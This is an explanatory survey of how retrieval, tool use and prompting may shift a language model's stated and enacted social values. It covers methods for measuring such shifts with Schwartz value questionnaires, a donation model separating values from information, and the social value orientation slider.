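# Whether retrieval, tools and prompting change a language model's values, and how to measure it in social settings

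## Augmented language models and the values they express

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Chatbots use very large models, which developers train on enormous collections of writing and then train further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An augmented language model has something extra to draw on while it answers: documents from a search, a calculator or another outside program, a few solved examples, or room to work through the problem in writing first. Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023) gave these systems their name in their survey *Augmented Language Models*.

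Engineers developed retrieval, tools and prompting methods mostly to make models' answers more accurate. But people also ask models questions that have no correct answer, such as which of two employees deserves a promotion or how to divide a sum of money. Any answer to these questions puts some considerations ahead of others. Early research hardly examined whether the additions change these priorities, which is a separate question from whether they improve accuracy.

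### From context to answer

Text goes into a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The text so far is called the context. The model uses it to compute p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, given all the tokens before it. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards.

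A model therefore has no memory of its own between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a course at Leiden University, describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt and returns an answer. A chatbot appears to remember the conversation because its software sends the earlier turns with each new message.

Suppose a manager asks a language model: "We have a €9,000 bonus for Amira, Ben and Chen. Amira won our biggest contract, Ben works the longest hours and Chen was ill for three months. How should I split it?" After the model has written "Amira should receive €", the most likely continuation might be 3,000 if the request is the only other text in the context. If a sentence from a company policy on rewarding sales comes before the request, 4,500 might become more likely. The model's weights are the same in both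 cases, but the policy sentence is now part of the context, and the model uses the whole context to calculate each new token. A mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier token counts in that calculation.

Trivial changes can also change a model's answers. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that adding or removing a comma, or using a different random seed, sometimes determines whether a method works at all. If the split of answers changes after someone adds a document, the document's content may not be the reason.

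### One request, four additions

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and pasting the best matches into the context. Before any request arrives, software converts the documents to clean text, cuts them into overlapping chunks, and indexes each chunk by its words and by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the manager's request arrives, the system turns it into search queries, fetches candidate chunks, re-ranks them with a slower and more accurate model, and sends the best ones to the language model with the request. In van Duijn and colleagues' sample code, the system fetches 200 candidates and keeps eight. The language model then writes an answer with citations.

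For the bonus, those eight chunks might come from a staff handbook with a rule on rewarding sales, or from a works agreement with a rule protecting people on sick leave. The search ranks them by relevance, which doesn't show whether their rules are fair. One common technique could also make retrieval circular. The model drafts a guess, and the system looks for passages that resemble it. If the guess is an equal split, the search may favour documents that recommend equal splits, which then look like independent evidence for the model's initial leaning.

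Tool calling lets a model use an outside program by generating text in a set format. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *What Are Tools Anyway?* with a question about the weather. The model begins its answer, then generates the name of a weather tool with any arguments in brackets. Generation stops while a server runs the tool, and resumes once the result ("sunny") has replaced the call in the text. A bonus assistant could use a payroll tool in the same way. If the tool returns a salary for Ben that is half of Amira's, a split that favours Ben may become more likely. If the assistant also has a payment tool, it can move money as well as give advice, because running the call makes the payment.

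The model also needs to have some description of its tools, and with a small toolbox the usual method is to put the descriptions in the context. So a payment tool changes the input even in a conversation where the model never calls it. Tools complicate measurement too. A bare model yields the probability of its next token directly. With tools, as Mialon and colleagues point out, one would have to add up over every possible tool use c:

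p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σ_c p(c) · p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c)

That sum may be impossible to compute in practice, so a researcher will usually have to estimate how often the assistant favours Ben by running it many times and counting.

A language model tends to continue the pattern set by examples in its prompt. The company that built the assistant might put two earlier cases ahead of the request: €6,000 split among three people, €2,000 each, and €8,000 split among four people, €2,000 each. The most likely continuation is another equal split. Researchers call this few-shot prompting or in-context learning, though no weights change, and removing the examples removes whatever the model had picked up from them. Mialon and colleagues report that performance depends heavily on the choice, format and order of the examples. That is a nuisance in arithmetic, where there is a right answer, but in the bonus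 case it means that whoever picks the examples can influence the split, perhaps without noticing.

In step-by-step reasoning, the added text comes from the model itself. The original method, chain-of-thought prompting, uses solved examples that include the intermediate steps. A later version drops the examples and appends the sentence "Let's think step by step". In both versions, the model writes out some working, which becomes context for its answer. If the working opens with Ben's long hours, the figures that follow depend on that opening. Mialon and colleagues wrote that nobody yet fully understood whether the model was really reasoning or simply producing a longer context that made the correct answer more likely.

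The effect on accuracy was still large. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 15.6% to 46.9%. Adding a calculator did not change that score, but it raised the score of Google's PaLM from 54% to 58%. Both models are long out of date, but the figures give a sense of how much extra text can change a model's answers, at least on questions with right and wrong answers.

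The harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and loop of actions. It runs the searches, executes the tool calls and puts the results back into the context. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic large language model (LLM) as an LLM plus a harness, where "agentic" means that the system acts, observes the effect and adapts. Two products can use the same model and behave differently because their harnesses differ.

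### What the surveys covered, 2023 to 2026

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Mialon and twelve co-authors, all at Meta, traced language models' faults, such as invented facts and bad arithmetic, to a design that relies on one set of weights and a limited context. They saw better context as the remedy. They defined reasoning as breaking a complex task into subtasks that the model can solve more easily, alone or with tools. They defined a tool as an external module, typically called by a rule or a special token, whose output goes into the model's context, and acting as calling a tool that affects the virtual or physical world and observing the result.

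They sorted the literature along three axes: reasoning, the use of tools (including acting), and how a model gains these abilities, whether through prompts and fixed rules or through training. The four additions do not fit neatly into this scheme, in which retrieval is one kind of tool and examples in the prompt are a way of teaching a model to reason or use tools.

Mialon and colleagues wrote very little about values in their survey. The benefits they expected from augmentation were truthfulness, better handling of uncertainty, interpretability and greater capability. They touched on values in a remark about training from human feedback, which they thought could bring models closer to preferences that are hard to write down as a formula, but they set aside work on training helpful and harmless assistants as out of scope. In a short passage on ethics, they warned that answers based on tools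 may look more authoritative than they are. They also distinguished passive tools, which gather information, from active ones, which let a model affect the world with no human checking. These concerns are about the damage an augmented model could do, and they did not ask whether its priorities would still match those of the model without the additions.

A year later Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, offered what they considered a broader definition. They defined a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its arguments. The output no longer has to return to the context, so a payment tool that sends nothing back qualifies. Retrieval that the harness runs automatically for every request fits less well, because the model generates no call, although they do count retrieval systems among the users of tools. They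 also grouped tools by function. In the bonus assistant, the payroll lookup is a perception tool, the payment is an action tool and a calculator would be a computation tool. In their view, payroll access would make the model an agent, but a calculator alone arguably would not.

By October 2026, social behaviour had become a subject in its own right, and Van Duijn and colleagues devote a whole part of their book to it, including sections on cooperation, politeness and moral judgment. They treat a basic model's output as its behaviour, but for an agentic system they may also include the actions it takes along the way. They report that many researchers expect memory, tools and reasoning to improve models' social grounding, but that direct evidence for this is scarce and mixed. They also review research on cognitive abilities, such as tracking what other people believe. For agentic systems, they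 find little evidence even about behaviour, and for most of these abilities nobody has yet studied the model's internal workings while it interacts.

### Three things that people call a base model

A comparison between an augmented model and "the base model" needs to specify which model that is. Machine-learning researchers often mean the pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text and has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Van Duijn and colleagues use the phrase this way when they describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by applying reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to a base model. Given the manager's request, a pretrained model might well continue it with more questions from the manager.

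Wang and colleagues use "base LM" differently, to mean the general-purpose model that plans the work and calls the tools. Their example is GPT-4, which has already been trained to follow instructions and lacks only the tools.

A chatbot is already an augmented model, though an ordinary user would probably think of it as the model without augmentation. Most chatbots come with a hidden system prompt, which contains instructions such as giving the model a role or forbidding swearing, and some commercial products pass calculations to an outside program. A manager who asks a chatbot about the bonus, pastes in a policy document and asks again is therefore comparing two augmented models.

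The choice of baseline matters because the difference between an augmented assistant and a pretrained model includes the effects of all later training, which are likely to be large for values. Some well-known systems in the 2023 survey have this problem. OpenAI made WebGPT, a model that browses the web, by training GPT-3 further on human demonstrations and preferences, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the browser. Reasoning models have the same problem because developers now train step-by-step reasoning into the weights.

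Measuring the effect of an addition requires running the same trained model, with the same weights, with and without it. From here on, the augmented model is the model with the addition being tested, and the bare model is the same model without it. "Base model" means the bare model unless the text specifies otherwise. A bare model may still have a system prompt, provided the augmented model has the same one.

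### Stated and enacted values

A model's stated values are the priorities expressed in its answers to questions about values (whether a model can have values in any deeper sense is in dispute). *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses a question that names two conflicting values and asks in how many of 100 such conflicts the model would prioritize the first. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) has models rate ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory as something to encourage (+1), treat neutrally (0) or discourage (−1) when advising a user. In the bonus example, a researcher might ask about equality and reward for achievement.

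Enacted values are the priorities a model shows in its choices or actions when values conflict. In the manager's case, they show in how the model splits the bonus, whatever it answered about equality. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares answers to a values questionnaire with choices in scenarios and finds only a weak correspondence, in people as well as in models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar gap between knowing and doing, using the example of a player who correctly predicts that the opponent will play rock and then plays scissors. An addition could therefore change one kind of value without changing the other. For example, a retrieved essay on equality might change every answer the model gives about fairness but not how it splits the bonus.

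## What counts as a change of values

Suppose a researcher gives the same value test to a bare model and an augmented model, and the augmented model scores lower. The value shift is the measured difference between their scores, and it can have several causes. The augmented model may give less weight to other people's interests, which is the only one of these causes that is a change of values in the ordinary sense. It may also have new information, face different options, have instructions to act for someone, or have produced a different answer by chance.

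### Values and information

Imagine an agent with €10 that it can keep or give to a charity. If the gift helps, someone else gains €20, and p is the probability that it helps. The agent's weight on others, w, is how much it counts another person's gain relative to its own. At w = 1 both count equally, and at w = 0 only its own gain counts. The agent donates if

w × 20 × p > 10

With w = 0.8 and p = 0.9, the left side is 14.4 and the agent donates. If a search result then lowers the agent's estimate of p to 0.4, the left side falls to 6.4 and the agent keeps the money. The search has not changed w, but a researcher who saw only the two choices might conclude that it had made the agent selfish.

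A single choice doesn't show whether w or p changed, because it depends only on their product. An agent with w = 0.35 and p = 0.9 values the donation at 6.3 and also keeps its money. To separate the two, an experimenter can state p in the question, vary it, and find the value at which the agent starts to donate. For w = 0.8, that value is p = 0.625. If the augmented model starts to donate at the same value, its weight on others hasn't changed. If it donates only above p = 0.9, its weight has dropped to about 0.56.

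Decision theorists draw the same line in more general terms. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, distinguish a utility function, which records how much an agent values each outcome, from a world model, which covers what is true or likely. The two combine in the expected utility formula:

U(L) = E[U(o)]

The value of a gamble is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the donation example, w belongs to the utility function and p to the world model. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences fitted this formula more closely, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. That makes it more reasonable to treat w and p as separate in a large model, although no model fitted the formula perfectly.

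### Testing for a change of information

A fairly simple test shows whether information explains a value shift. The researcher lists the facts that the augmented model received, rewrites them as short neutral sentences, and gives them to the bare model with the same question. If the difference between the two models' answers disappears, the facts were responsible.

Suppose the bare model donates in 80% of runs and the augmented model in 30%. If the bare model also donates in about 30% of runs once it has the facts, information explains nearly all of the shift. If it still donates in 60% with the facts, they explain 20 of the 50 percentage points, and the other 30 need another explanation.

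That explanation may still not be a change in values. The augmented model may have different options or a different role. Its answers may also depend on the wording or amount of added text, which calls for a separate control. It may also give more weight to a search result than to an unsourced sentence, so that the same facts lead to a different p. Asking both models for their estimate of p would help to check this.

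The test is also biased towards finding too few changes of values. A plain fact about a stranger's suffering could conceivably raise w itself, but the test would count this as information.

### Random variation

Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights each question ten times. On a 40-item values questionnaire with a six-point scale, GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every item, while Mistral-7B never changed an answer. On 1,613 scenarios with two options, GLM4-9B never changed its choice of action, but Llama-3-8B did in 29.3% of them. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of answer options partly explains why consistency differed between the two tasks.

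This standard is strict because a model fails if its answer changes even once in ten runs. A model with a 5% chance of giving its less usual answer on each run would fail about 40% of the time. The models are also small ones from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models. Still, a researcher who asks each model once could easily mistake this variation for a value shift.

An addition can also make answers noisier without changing the order of a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

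P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the means are 1 apart and each σ is 0.5, the model chooses x about 92% of the time. Raise each σ to 1.5 and the figure drops to 68%, though x is still worth just as much more than y on average. If an addition pulls every preference towards 50% and leaves the ranking intact, noise is the likelier explanation.

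### Four hard cases

**A report that the charity is fraudulent.** An agent retrieves an auditor's report and stops donating. If p has fallen to 0.05, even an agent with w = 0.8 gets only 0.8 from the formula, so it would keep the money under its old values too. The bare model should also refuse once it reads the auditor's finding in a plain sentence. The case is harder if the agent then refuses every other charity. It may have concluded that charities in general are less reliable, which is information, or it may have become less willing to help. Telling the agent that p is high for a different charity would separate these explanations.

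**An essay praising self-interest.** The essay might include factual claims that could lower p, such as that gifts make people dependent. To separate out their effect, the researcher can give the bare model only those claims. If the agent that read the whole essay still needs a higher p before it donates than the bare model does, its choices imply a lower w. Of the four cases, this is the strongest candidate for a change of values.

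Published figures often mix the two effects. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model try for ten rounds to change another's position on moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases when the persuader relied on information and in 60.8% when it appealed to values. For DeepSeek V3.1, the figures were 37.8% and 41.7%, respectively. Geng and colleagues call all of these belief shifts, but we can't tell from the percentages alone how much of each came from w and how much from p.

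An agent whose only tools are "donate to charity A" and "donate to charity B" will donate even at w = 0, because it has no "do nothing" option. The researcher can add that option, or limit the bare model to the same two choices in its prompt.

This problem has come up in a dispute over Mazeika and colleagues' findings, which came from prompts that required an answer of "A" or "B". *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that some of the main findings did not replicate once a model could say that it was indifferent. As a partial safeguard, Mazeika and colleagues had asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always said "A" would be scored as indifferent. But a model with a very slight preference could still pick the same outcome every time, and the forced choice would make that preference look strong.

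An agent told to get the best price for a client will bargain harder than one with no client. This doesn't mean the agent has become greedier, just as a lawyer doesn't become greedier by pressing a client's claim. If the bare model bargains just as hard under the same instruction, the role explains the harder bargaining. The agent's own priorities could still show in what it refuses to do for the client, such as lying to the other side.

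A model can also stay in an assigned role after the task ends. Geng and colleagues ran debates in which each model was assigned a side, and afterwards GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases. Some of these changes may have been the model continuing to argue for its assigned side.

### Values in the trained model

Suppose the essay on self-interest makes an agent less generous at every p, and removing the essay eliminates the effect. Whether any values changed depends on what the values belong to. One view is that they belong to the trained model and context only elicits them.

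Mazeika and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They took 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They checked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. The larger the model, the better a single utility function predicted its choices. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Simple statistical readouts of the models' internal activity could also predict the utilities.

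The preferences were also stable under superficial changes. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, and when the questions were rephrased, contained typing errors or used different option labels. They barely drifted when the question came after long logs of software repairs.

If this view is right, the essay is just another input to an unchanged model, and changing the model's values requires changing its weights. Mazeika and colleagues did this by training a Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly.

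However, software logs have no bearing on whether to save a child from an illness, so stability under such irrelevant text is little evidence of stability under an essay that argues for a particular answer. Geng and colleagues found large changes after relevant arguments. The model's readiness to be persuaded is also in its weights, so a defender could say that these arguments only elicit existing values. But if every response to every context counts as eliciting existing values, no experiment could count against the view. A stricter version is easier to test. It implies that if the facts, options and role are the same, the switching point in the donation example should stay near 0.625 whatever else is in the context.

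### No stable values

Another position is that models have no stable values, only responses to context. Khan and colleagues tested five large models, including GPT-4o, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the model reply with a number instead of the full answer text. Neither change affects what the question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. The researchers ran the models at a setting meant to remove randomness, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

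They also found that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others, and that prompting a model to adopt a culture's perspective produced erratic answers. They cite Kovač and colleagues, who found that different ways of inducing a perspective gave inconsistent results across tasks and models. On this view, a researcher who reports that retrieval changed a model's values has only compared two of the many answers the model could give.

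This is hard to reconcile with the low rate of cycles, because answers that depended only on context would produce more of them. Both groups tested GPT-4o, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Differences in method probably explain some of it. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders and usually ten samples per prompt, and some of their comparisons were very easy. A model can reliably rank a kayak above an asteroid impact and still switch between "agree" and "strongly agree". Its broad priorities would then be more stable than its finer trade-offs, which include most social decisions, such as how to divide a bonus.

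In the donation example, instability would mean that the switching point moves when someone only rewords the question. A researcher can check this on the bare model before testing any addition. If rewording moves the switching point as much as the essay does, the researcher can't tell the essay's effect apart from this instability.

### Values in the whole system

A third group of researchers attributes values to the whole deployed system, including its tools, memory and instructions. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's values can differ from those of the language model inside it, because the agent acts on an environment, receives feedback and makes a series of connected decisions. There is also a practical reason for this view: people always encounter a model in some context, and the whole system carries out actions that affect them, such as moving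 their money.

A system's behaviour reflects everything about it, not just its values. A broken payment tool would make an agent look stingy, and a restricted menu of options would make it look generous. Dong and colleagues themselves describe values as priorities that hold across situations. By that standard, a system has values of its own only if its priorities stay much the same across tasks and wordings. In the donation example, the system would need a steady switching point that differs from the bare model's when both have the same facts, options and role.

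### The non-identity theorem

Dong and colleagues support their position partly with a theorem, published in May 2026, that they call Agent–LLM Value Non-Identity. It starts from a single source of model outputs with a fixed probability distribution, μ. These outputs become evidence about values through one of two channels. In the text-only channel, a scorer reads the model's answer. In the agent channel, the output may set off tool calls, and the scorer looks at what the agent did. Each channel has a function K(y, G), the probability that output y leads to evidence of type G. Averaging over all outputs gives the overall probability of that evidence:

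ν(G) = ∫ K(y, G) μ(dy)

Dong and colleagues define a channel's value profile as the set of average scores its evidence would receive under every possible scoring rule with bounded scores. Under the theorem, two channels have the same value profile exactly when they produce the same distribution of evidence.

If the distributions match, every average score must match too. The converse can be proved using rules that give 1 point for one type of evidence and 0 for everything else. The average score under such a rule is the probability of that evidence, so if the averages agree under all such rules, all the probabilities agree and the distributions are the same. By the second part of the theorem, the profiles match for every possible distribution of outputs only if both channels treat each individual output in the same way.

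Dong and colleagues give a minimal example with one type of evidence, such as a payment to another person. The same model output never leads to a payment in the text-only channel, but does so with some probability greater than 0 in the agent channel. A rule that counts payments therefore gives the two channels different scores.

The theorem therefore shows that sharing a model does not guarantee sharing a value profile, though Dong and colleagues add that the profiles need not always differ. This result follows mostly from their definition of a value profile as a summary of the evidence. Under that definition, any difference in the evidence counts as a difference in values, including one that comes from new information, a missing option or an assigned role. The same proof would apply to two versions of a questionnaire with the answers in opposite orders.

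The theorem also doesn't show how much the profiles differ. In the minimal example, they count as non-identical whether p is one half, which would matter a great deal to anyone who relied on the agent, or one in a million, which nobody would notice.

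## Measuring social values with questionnaires and allocation choices

Questionnaires and allocation tasks can both measure a model's values with and without an addition such as retrieval, a tool or a prompt. A questionnaire gives a profile of stated values. In an allocation task, someone repeatedly divides money between themselves and another person, and their choices give a single number for the weight they put on the other person's gain. Psychologists designed both for people, and some of the assumptions behind them fail for language models.

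### Ten values and forty portraits

Many questionnaire studies of language models use Schwartz's theory of basic values. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognize. Nine of them fall into four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |
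| Self-enhancement | Power (control over people and resources), achievement (personal success) |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint and obedience), tradition (respect for customs) |

The tenth, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. The values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience conflict between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, and between openness to change and conservation. So if an essay makes a model rate power higher, the theory predicts that the model will rate universalism lower. A model that rates both higher may be agreeing more with everything.

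The 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) measures the ten values with short descriptions of people, called portraits. A typical portrait, from Gosling Lab's *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, is: "She likes to take risks. She is always looking for adventures." Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"). The raw score for a value is the mean rating of its portraits.

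People use rating scales differently, so researchers usually centre the scores by subtracting each respondent's mean rating of all 40 portraits. Suppose a bare model averages 3.5 over the whole questionnaire and 4.5 on benevolence, while an augmented model averages 4.5 and 5.5. Both have a centred benevolence score of +1.0, so benevolence has the same relative priority in both, even though the augmented model's ratings are higher overall.

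Centred scores are relative, so they can change even for values whose ratings stayed the same. In a 21-item version of the questionnaire, three items measure universalism, according to GESIS, a German social science institute. If an essay raises the ratings of these three items by one point each, the overall mean rises by 3/21, or 0.14. The centred score for universalism rises by 0.86, and the other nine scores fall by 0.14 even though the model answered those items as before. It is therefore safer to report the raw ratings too.

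A model's scores also depend on how the questionnaire items are presented and worded. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince used a 57-item revision that divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones. They gave it to GPT-4o-mini 300 times in each of five formats. On a scale from 0 to 5, the mean score for societal security was 1.71 when each item came in a separate prompt, 2.79 when all the items came in one prompt, and 4.28 when they came one after another in a conversation. Replacing neutral pronouns with feminine ones significantly changed 8 of the 19 scores.

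Hyland and colleagues also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the items for a value rise and fall together across respondents. When all the items were in one prompt, 16 of the 19 values reached the threshold of 0.60, but none did when the items were in separate prompts. They conclude that a model needs some surrounding context to reason coherently about values.

Cronbach's alpha could also be low because the respondents were 300 runs of one model, which differ only by chance. When each item is asked in a separate prompt, the answer to one can't influence the next, so nothing makes the items rise and fall together. Alpha should then be close to 0 even if the model's values are perfectly stable.

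Some scores are also already near the maximum. GPT-4o-mini gave the items on equality and justice the highest rating in almost every run, so a document that strengthened this value would have no visible effect.

### Items from real conversations

Few people ask a chatbot whether it resembles someone who likes adventures, so Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built *Value Portrait* from more realistic requests. They selected 104 requests from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five different replies to each, for 520 items in total. They recruited 681 people, about 46 of whom rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. The same people filled in the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire. A reply became an item for benevolence if people with high benevolence scores tended to rate it as similar to their own thoughts.

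The more common method is to have people or a language model read a text and label the value it seems to express. Han and colleagues checked samples from two datasets built this way against the values of people who identified with the texts. The labels matched for only 5% of the items in one dataset and 10% in the other. In their own first attempt, they had GPT-4o write replies to express particular values, which succeeded 11.25% of the time.

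They counted a correlation between a reply and a value if it was stronger than 0.3 and statistically significant (p < 0.05), and 549 correlations qualified. This filter is fairly loose, because with 46 raters a correlation that strong appears by chance about 4% of the time, and they tested 5,200 (520 replies times ten values). Around 200 of the 549 might therefore be due to chance. These would probably add noise to a model's scores more than reverse them.

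Han and colleagues scored each model by having it rate the same replies under six prompts, three of which reversed the answer options, and then averaging and centring the ratings. Most of the 44 models scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on power, achievement and tradition. Small models scored about the same on all ten values, which could mean that their priorities are balanced or that they can't tell the items apart. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini scored higher on benevolence than the average of the other GPT models, though their training also differed.

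One result raises doubts about what the separate scores measure. When Han and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to prioritize benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They take this as a sign that GPT-4o doesn't understand benevolence deeply. Alternatively, the benevolence score may have had little room to rise, or some replies may appeal to both values. If a retrieved document about kindness produced the same pattern, a researcher might report a shift towards security.

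The validation also applies only to people. A person may feel close to a kind reply because they care about others, while a model may give it the same rating because it resembles replies its developers trained it to produce.

### Answers compared with choices

*Knowing But Not Doing* compares answers to the PVQ-40 with choices of action. Its scenarios are 3,000 Reddit posts seeking advice on work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote one action per value for every post, and the researchers divided the 20 actions into five questions with four options each. In one scenario, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old son to his new partner's house without consulting the mother. The mother's four options are to insist on a say in such plans, propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, focus on her son's enjoyment, or remind the father of their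 family traditions.

Nine models answered all 15,000 questions, and Grok-4 answered a tenth of them. The analysis also included 47 people in the United States, who answered about 107 questions each. Each value's score was the share of questions in which the respondent chose it, minus the 10% expected by chance.

Questionnaire scores and choices correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. These correlations are weak, but each is calculated from only ten points, one for each value. With so few points, an observed correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Averaging over ten models barely narrows this range, because their profiles were so similar.

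In the scenarios, every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher. The models may share values, or some of the options may be better advice. For example, proposing a meeting is a sensible step for a parent with almost any priorities. The human participants' average profile also correlated with the models' at 0.99, although individual people differed widely. Matching an average isn't a demanding test, since *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that most societies' averages rank the values in a similar order.

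Scores from the allocation choices varied by 2.5% on average when the prompt was reworded, compared with 9.3% for the PVQ-40 questionnaire. This stability should make a value shift easier to detect, unless the choices are stable because one option is so much better than the rest that adding retrieval, tools or prompts wouldn't change the answer.

### The social value orientation slider

None of these tests measures how much of its own gain an agent would give up for someone else, which psychologists call social value orientation. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) expresses it as an angle. In each of six items, the respondent picks a point on a line between two ways of dividing money with another person. In item 1 below, the respondent always gets 85 and decides only how much the other person gets. In item 5, every unit the respondent gives up goes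 to the other person.

The angle comes from the mean payoffs over the six items:

SVO = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

Suppose a bare model and an augmented model make these choices, with the model's own payoff first:

| Item | Range | Bare model | Augmented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85:85 to 85:15 | 85:85 | 85:85 |
| 2 | 85:15 to 100:50 | 100:50 | 100:50 |
| 3 | 50:100 to 85:85 | 85:85 | 85:85 |
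| 4 | 50:100 to 85:15 | 50:100 | 50:100 |
| 5 | 100:50 to 50:100 | 75:75 | 100:50 |
| 6 | 100:50 to 85:85 | 85:85 | 100:50 |
| Mean | | 80:80 | 86.7:70 |
| Angle | | 45° | 28.6° |

For the bare model, the formula gives arctan(30/30), or 45°. For the augmented model, it gives arctan(20/36.7), or 28.6°.

Murphy and colleagues also define four categories. Respondents above 57.15° are altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° individualistic, and those below −12.04° competitive. Each boundary lies halfway between the angles that perfectly consistent respondents in adjacent categories would produce. For example, someone who only maximizes their own payoff scores at most 7.82° and someone who maximizes the joint total scores at least 37.09°, so the boundary between individualistic and prosocial is the midpoint, 22.45°.

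Both models in the example are "prosocial", so reporting only the categories would hide the 16° drop in angle. Murphy and colleagues also advise against using the categories. A 16° drop is large by human standards. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) studied a Dutch panel of 495 people who took the test monthly for half a year. The mean angle was 28.4°, with a standard deviation of 13.0°, and about 93% of month-to-month changes were below 13.6°.

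Classifying models by their angle can hide a large change in w, the weight on others in the donation example. Suppose an agent maximizes its own payoff plus w times the other person's. In item 4, moving from 85:15 to 50:100 lowers the agent's payoff by 35 and raises the other person's by 85, so the agent prefers the move if w is above 35/85, or 0.41. In item 6, moving from 100:50 to 85:85 lowers the agent's payoff by 15 and raises the other person's by 35, so w must be above 15/35, or 0.43. The augmented model makes the generous choice in item 4 but not in item 6, which puts its w between 0.41 and 0.43. The bare model's choices fit w = 1, where it would be indifferent in item 5 and could choose the midpoint. Both models are labeled "prosocial", even though w is less than half as large in the augmented model.

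For this kind of agent, the angle is 7.8° at every w from just above 0 to 0.41, and 37.1° at every w from 0.43 to just below 1. A tiny change in w around 0.42 can therefore shift the angle by 29.3°, while a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 doesn't change it at all. Real respondents may also care about equality, which produces angles in between. Publishing the six choices along with the angle would let readers tell these cases apart.

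The slider measures people fairly consistently. In Murphy and colleagues' test, 46 people took it twice, a week apart, and their angles correlated at 0.915. In the Dutch panel, correlations between months were at least 0.66. But the angle predicts other behaviour only modestly. Among 100 people, it correlated at 0.239 with cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating. *Test-retest reliability of the SVO slider measure and other psychometric measures* cites an earlier study that found only weak correlations with self-reported helpful behaviour.

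*Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* finds that the slider classifies random answers in an unbalanced way. An agent that picks points at random averages about 80 for itself and 62.5 for the other person, which gives an angle of 22.6°, just inside the prosocial category. If retrieval, tools or prompting only make a model's answers noisier, a model that started at 45° will move towards 22.6° and appear more selfish.

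One safeguard is to discard inconsistent answers. The distance between the mean payoffs and the point 50:50 is about 42 for both models in the table, and inconsistent choices make it shorter. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues removed answers with a distance below 35 and those that implied contradictory preferences, which together excluded about 14% of their responses. A study of an augmented model should report how many answers these checks exclude for each version, since a rise in that number would suggest noise.

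The six items also don't fully separate a wish for equal shares from a wish for the largest total, so Murphy and colleagues provide nine further items. They calculate the average distance of a respondent's choices from the most equal option (d₁) and from the option with the largest total (d₂). The index d₁ / (d₁ + d₂) runs from 0 for a pure preference for equality to 1 for a pure preference for the largest total. Among 79 people who chose prosocially throughout, 54% were closer to equality.

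### From an assigned value to a default one

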